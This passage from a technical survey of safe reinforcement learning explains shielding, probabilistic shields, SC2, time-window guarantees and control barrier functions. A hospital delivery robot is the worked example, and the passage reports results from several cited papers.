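Delayed observations shrink the set of safe states. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) treats a delay of δ steps as a game in which the agent must choose each action δ steps in advance. A state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one, so the program can increase the delay one step at a time and discard unsafe states as it goes. In the seven-cell corridor, the farthest cell where a robot with no delay can safely wait for an alarm is cell 5. With a one-second delay, the robot's next action is already fixed when the alarm starts, so the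 limit is cell 4. With a two-second delay, the limit is cell 3.

If several corrections are safe, the shield can select the one that leaves the most room for later mistakes or delays. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes tests of these shields in the driving simulator CARLA, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections. The shields are designed for the longest possible delay, so the designer needs an upper limit on that delay and a model of the traffic.

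### Allowing a small risk

The definition of W treats every possible outcome alike, however unlikely. Suppose each move in the corridor fails with probability 5% and leaves the robot where it was. Five failures in a row are then possible even in cell 1, so W no longer contains any corridor state, and the only safe policy is to stay in the ward forever.

A probabilistic shield instead compares the chance of meeting the deadline with a threshold. If the robot is in cell i when an alarm starts, it meets the deadline when at least i of its next five moves succeed.

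| Cell when the alarm starts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the deadline | over 99.999% | 99.997% | 99.88% | 97.7% | 77.4% |

With a threshold of 99%, the robot may go as far as cell 3. A threshold of 95% also allows cell 4.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of shields with different thresholds in two small grid worlds, one with lava that the agent could slip into and the other with an adversary that could catch it. The software computed each shield once, before training, from a model that the user did not have to write. On average over five runs, shielded agents in the lava world earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In the other world, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary.

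A threshold on single actions does not limit the total risk, because small risks add up over a run. The shield must also track the risk the robot has already taken.

SC2, the algorithm by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, does this by adding to the state a promise, the probability that the agent will obey the rule from that point on. At each step, the agent chooses a probability for each action and a new promise for each possible next state. The average of the new promises, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must be at least the current promise.

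Suppose the current promise is 0.99 and the agent takes an action with a 1% chance of an immediate violation. The promise after a violation is 0, so it must be 1 in the other 99% of cases to keep the average at 0.99 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99). After taking this risk once, the agent can therefore take no more. Before training, the program computes which promises are achievable in each state, and the agent may choose only from those. If the neural network's output falls outside the permitted set, SC2 blends it with a choice known to be safe. The paper proves that such a choice always exists.

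SC2 can also enforce nested requirements in its fragment of PCTL. The experiments used

P≥q (G P≥0.6 (G ¬unsafe))

with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The inner part describes states from which the agent has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. In a real application, a human might take over in any other state. The whole formula says that, with probability at least q, a run never needs such a takeover. Even with q = 0.9, one run in ten may leave these states and end in a violation, so the experiments show how the method works with limits far looser than a hospital would accept.

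The four test environments were a buffer for streamed data, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and two versions of Pac-Man with one ghost. The larger Pac-Man had more than 100,000 states even without the coins, which the safety calculation ignored. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report only how much reward the agents earned and rely on their proof for safety. The proof requires the transition probabilities of the safety-relevant part of the MDP. A designer can read these from a game's code, but can't do the same for a setting such as a hospital.

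### Meeting time windows in every episode

Some tasks require the robot to arrive somewhere in time, and approximate knowledge of its movements can be enough to guarantee this with a chosen probability. Aksaray and colleagues need to know only which outcomes each action can have and which outcome has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose the agent is d steps from completing its task, has k steps left, and no error sets it back by more than one step. Each error then costs at most two steps, the lost one and one to make up for it. The agent can afford i_max errors, where i_max is (k − d)/2 rounded down, so its chance of success is at least

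Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i_max

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to place i errors among k steps. With 10 steps left, 6 steps to go and ε = 0.1, the agent can afford two errors and succeeds with probability at least 93%.

Before training, the program removes any action that could lead to a state where this bound is below the chosen level. If no action remains, the agent moves directly toward completion.

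In the test, a simulated drone on an 8 × 8 grid had to pick up a package, deliver it and return to base within 62 steps, earning reward for monitoring other areas on the way. With a required probability of 70%, it completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. A standard learner that earned reward only for completing the task did so in 35.8%, because it failed so often early on. The guarantee covers finishing the whole task within the episode, so the drone may miss an intermediate deadline and catch up later.

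Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows*, remove this loophole. They assume a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability and work backwards from the end of the episode. A final state has the value f = 1 if the agent has met every window and 0 otherwise. For earlier states,

κ(s, a) = the smallest value of Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′) that the bounds allow

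f(s) = the largest κ(s, a) over all actions a

Suppose an action leads to its intended state, where f = 0.98, with probability at least 0.92, and otherwise to a state where f = 0.60. In the worst case, κ is 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.60, or about 0.95. If the required level is 0.9, the program still removes the action, because f must be at least 0.9 in every possible next state. When no action passes this test, the agent switches to a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest κ. The guarantee holds because the agent's last free choice always leads to a state from which the fallback succeeds often enough.

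In the basic version, the agent then has to follow the fallback until the task ends, which leaves little time for earning reward. A second version splits the episode into stages, and the agent can choose its own actions again after each one. The required probabilities for the stages multiply to give the overall requirement, so four stages with equal requirements need about 97.4% each to reach 90% overall.

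Lin and colleagues tested both versions on a 6 × 6 grid with four deliveries or visits in a row, each with its own time window. Moves went wrong 3% of the time. The table shows the staged version's results over a million training episodes, except for the average reward, which was measured afterwards.

| Assumed error rate | Required probability | Training episodes that met all windows | Average reward |
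|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 78.9% | 79.0 |
| 3% | 90% | 98.0% | 49.8 |
| 8% | 90% | 99.7% | 38.8 |
| 13% | 90% | 99.9% | 20.7 |

The basic version scored only 20.9 with the settings in the second row. In the last two rows, cautiously overestimating the error rate by 10 percentage points cut the reward by more than half. A designer who knows nothing about the probabilities would have to set every bound to 0 or 1. The worst case is then usually certain failure, and the theorem no longer applies.

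For the delivery robot's alarm rule, the hospital could allow the probability of an alarm to be anything from 0 to 1 and bound only the movement errors. The calculation would then prepare the robot for an alarm at the worst possible moment.

### Control barrier functions

The methods so far choose from a list of actions, but a robot's motors accept any acceleration within a range. A control barrier function h(x) handles this case. It is positive or zero in a safe set and negative outside it. The controller may choose only actions for which

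dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

For the robot heading toward the MRI room, a suitable function is h = d − v²/2, where d is its distance from the door. This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If u is the robot's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u), and the condition becomes

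u ≤ −1 + γ(d − v²/2)/v

With γ = 1 and a speed of 2 meters per second, the robot may hold its speed when it is 4 meters from the door. At 3 meters it must brake at 0.5 meters per second squared or more, and at 2 meters it must brake fully. If the agent chooses an action that breaks the condition, an optimization program replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition.

A poor choice of h can make the condition impossible to meet. With h = d, the condition would be v ≤ γd, which limits the speed but does not account for the time the robot needs to brake. For γ = 1, a robot moving at 2 meters per second would satisfy the condition until it was 2 meters from the door. It would then have to slow down at 2 meters per second squared, twice its maximum braking rate.

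### Reaching moving targets before their deadlines

A barrier function can also enforce a deadline if its value depends on time. Yüksel and colleagues chain several such functions so that an agent reaches a series of moving targets on time. For the first target,

b₁ = τ₁ − (D₁ + w₁τ₁) / (u_max − d_max)

- τ₁ is the time left before the deadline.
- D₁ is the current distance to the target, and w₁ is the target's top speed. D₁ + w₁τ₁ is therefore the distance if the target spends all the remaining time moving away.
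- u_max is the agent's top speed, and d_max is the most that disturbances such as wind can slow it down.

The fraction is the worst-case travel time, so b₁ is the time to spare. Suppose the agent can move at 2 meters per second, disturbances can slow it by 0.5, and a charger 12 meters away can move at 0.5. With 20 seconds left, the worst-case distance is 22 meters, the travel time is 14.7 seconds, and the agent has 5.3 seconds to spare.

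For the second target, the method also subtracts the worst-case travel time between the two targets. Suppose the second charger is 15 meters from the first, has the same top speed and must receive a visit within 50 seconds. The worst-case distance between them is 15 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 50 meters, which takes 33.3 seconds. This gives

b₂ = 50 − 14.7 − 33.3 = 2

The agent therefore has only 2 seconds to spare, although the first deadline alone would allow 5.3. The method always enforces the smallest of these values. The agent can explore freely while that value is well above zero. As the value approaches zero, the correction pushes the agent toward the next target. Training episodes start only from positions where every value is at least zero.

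In the first simulation, the agent had to visit either of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps. It did so in 99.56% of training episodes. In the second, harder simulation, the agent had to reach two randomly moving targets in separate time windows, stay in each for 10 steps, and regularly visit a charger. Its success rate was 95.2%. In both simulations, the agent earned less reward than one trained without the requirement because the visits took it away from the rewarding area.

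In most of the failures, the agent arrived late. The optimization program includes a slack variable ε, which relaxes the barrier condition when the agent cannot move fast enough to meet it. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the agent is then at most ε/γ late, but the program sets ε while running, so the designer has no fixed limit on lateness in advance. A late response may be acceptable for recharging, but it is a violation when a bed has to get through the corridor.

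The method also assumes that the agent can change its velocity instantly in any direction. The delivery robot needs 2 seconds to brake from full speed, so its travel time would have to include braking and turning. Although the learning algorithm needs no model, the correction depends on these simple dynamics, known speed and disturbance limits, and accurate target positions and velocities.

### Learning around a tested controller

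If a designer has a controller that already works, the agent can learn small changes to it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) first add random disturbances to the controller's commands and test whether it still obeys an STL formula. The agent then learns to choose disturbances from the same range, and finally they test the learned policy.

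Krasowski and colleagues' robot had to reach a goal and turn in a prescribed direction whenever it was about to come within 0.4 meters of a moving obstacle. All 50 test runs satisfied the formula for this task. A policy that failed in at least 5% of runs would pass all 50 at most 7.7% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), so they have 92.3% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. They also ran the learned policy on a real robot.

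This approach needs a simulator but no explicit model of the dynamics. Its weakness is the narrow range, which in this test was 0.002 meters per second for speed and 0.01 radians per second for turning. The average score, which combined safety with progress toward the goal, rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. The first test covers random disturbances, but the agent learned to choose mostly values near the edge of the range, so the final test is necessary and the guarantee does not strictly cover the training period.

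### Trusting the model instead of the policy

All these guarantees depend on assumptions, so a shield arguably only moves trust from the policy to the model. Suppose the hospital's shield assumes braking at 1 meter per second squared, but a freshly mopped floor allows only 0.8. The robot now needs 2.5 meters to stop from full speed. If the shield starts braking at 2 meters, the robot enters the MRI room at about 0.9 meters per second. Learning can make this error more harmful, because an agent rewarded for driving fast will often drive right up to the shield's limit.

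| Method | What must be true | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Shield based on W | The model includes every possible next state | The robot reaches a state from which it cannot avoid a violation |
| SC2 | The transition probabilities are correct | Violations are more frequent than the formula allows |
| Time-window methods | The true probabilities lie within the bounds | The success rate falls below the required level |
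| Chained barrier functions | The speed and disturbance limits hold | The agent arrives late |
| Learning around a controller | Test conditions match those in use | The measured failure rate does not apply |

The experiments do little to address the objection. In both time-window studies, for example, the assumed error rate was equal to or higher than the true one, so the results show the downside of excessive caution but not how badly the methods fail when the designer assumes too low a rate.

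A shield's model is much easier to check than the policy. A technician can measure the robot's braking distance on a wet floor in an afternoon and enter a cautious value, but nobody can inspect a neural network with thousands of weights in the same way. The model also needs to cover only what matters for safety, and it may include events that never happen. The robot can check some assumptions while it works. For instance, it can compare its actual braking distance with the assumed value and slow down if they differ.

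This reply is weaker where the model has to cover people or rare faults. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) criticize shields because the agent has to observe the whole MDP, including any opponents, to build one. Their own agent starts with limited knowledge of how it moves and observes only its immediate surroundings. It stays in a small region it expects to be safe and extends that region as it learns. Its safety early in training still depends on its initial knowledge.

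*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that estimates transition probabilities from data and updates as more data arrives. But the agent can learn about a forbidden action only by taking it, so the method has to give up some safety to allow exploration.

The objection is therefore correct that no shield gives an unconditional guarantee. But a shield still makes a difference, because a hospital can test, correct and update a list of speed limits and possible movements.

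### When no safe action is left

A robot that starts in W and behaves as the model predicts always has a safe action. It can run out of safe actions if it starts outside W, if a sensor fails or if the model is wrong. A shield that only lists safe actions then returns an empty list, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case.

An empty list is less serious in the time-window methods. It means that no action meets the required level after every possible outcome, but the fallback policy can still succeed with the required probability. The slack variable of Yüksel and colleagues instead allows a violation but keeps it small.

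A design flaw can also leave a shield with no valid output. If the shield treats "speed above 1" and "speed below 0.5" as unrelated statements, it may try to make both true at once. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) presents a method that accounts for such numerical relations when building the shield, so that a valid output always exists.

The right fallback depends on the rule. For the MRI room, full braking is usually best, because a robot that cannot stop in time will at least enter more slowly. For the alarm deadline, stopping is the worst choice, because the robot would keep blocking the corridor. If the robot is in cell 7 when an alarm sounds, it should drive the seven cells to the ward, even though it will arrive 2 seconds late. If both rules shared a single slack variable, the robot could instead take the shorter way out through the MRI room. The designer can prevent this by allowing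 slack only for the deadline.
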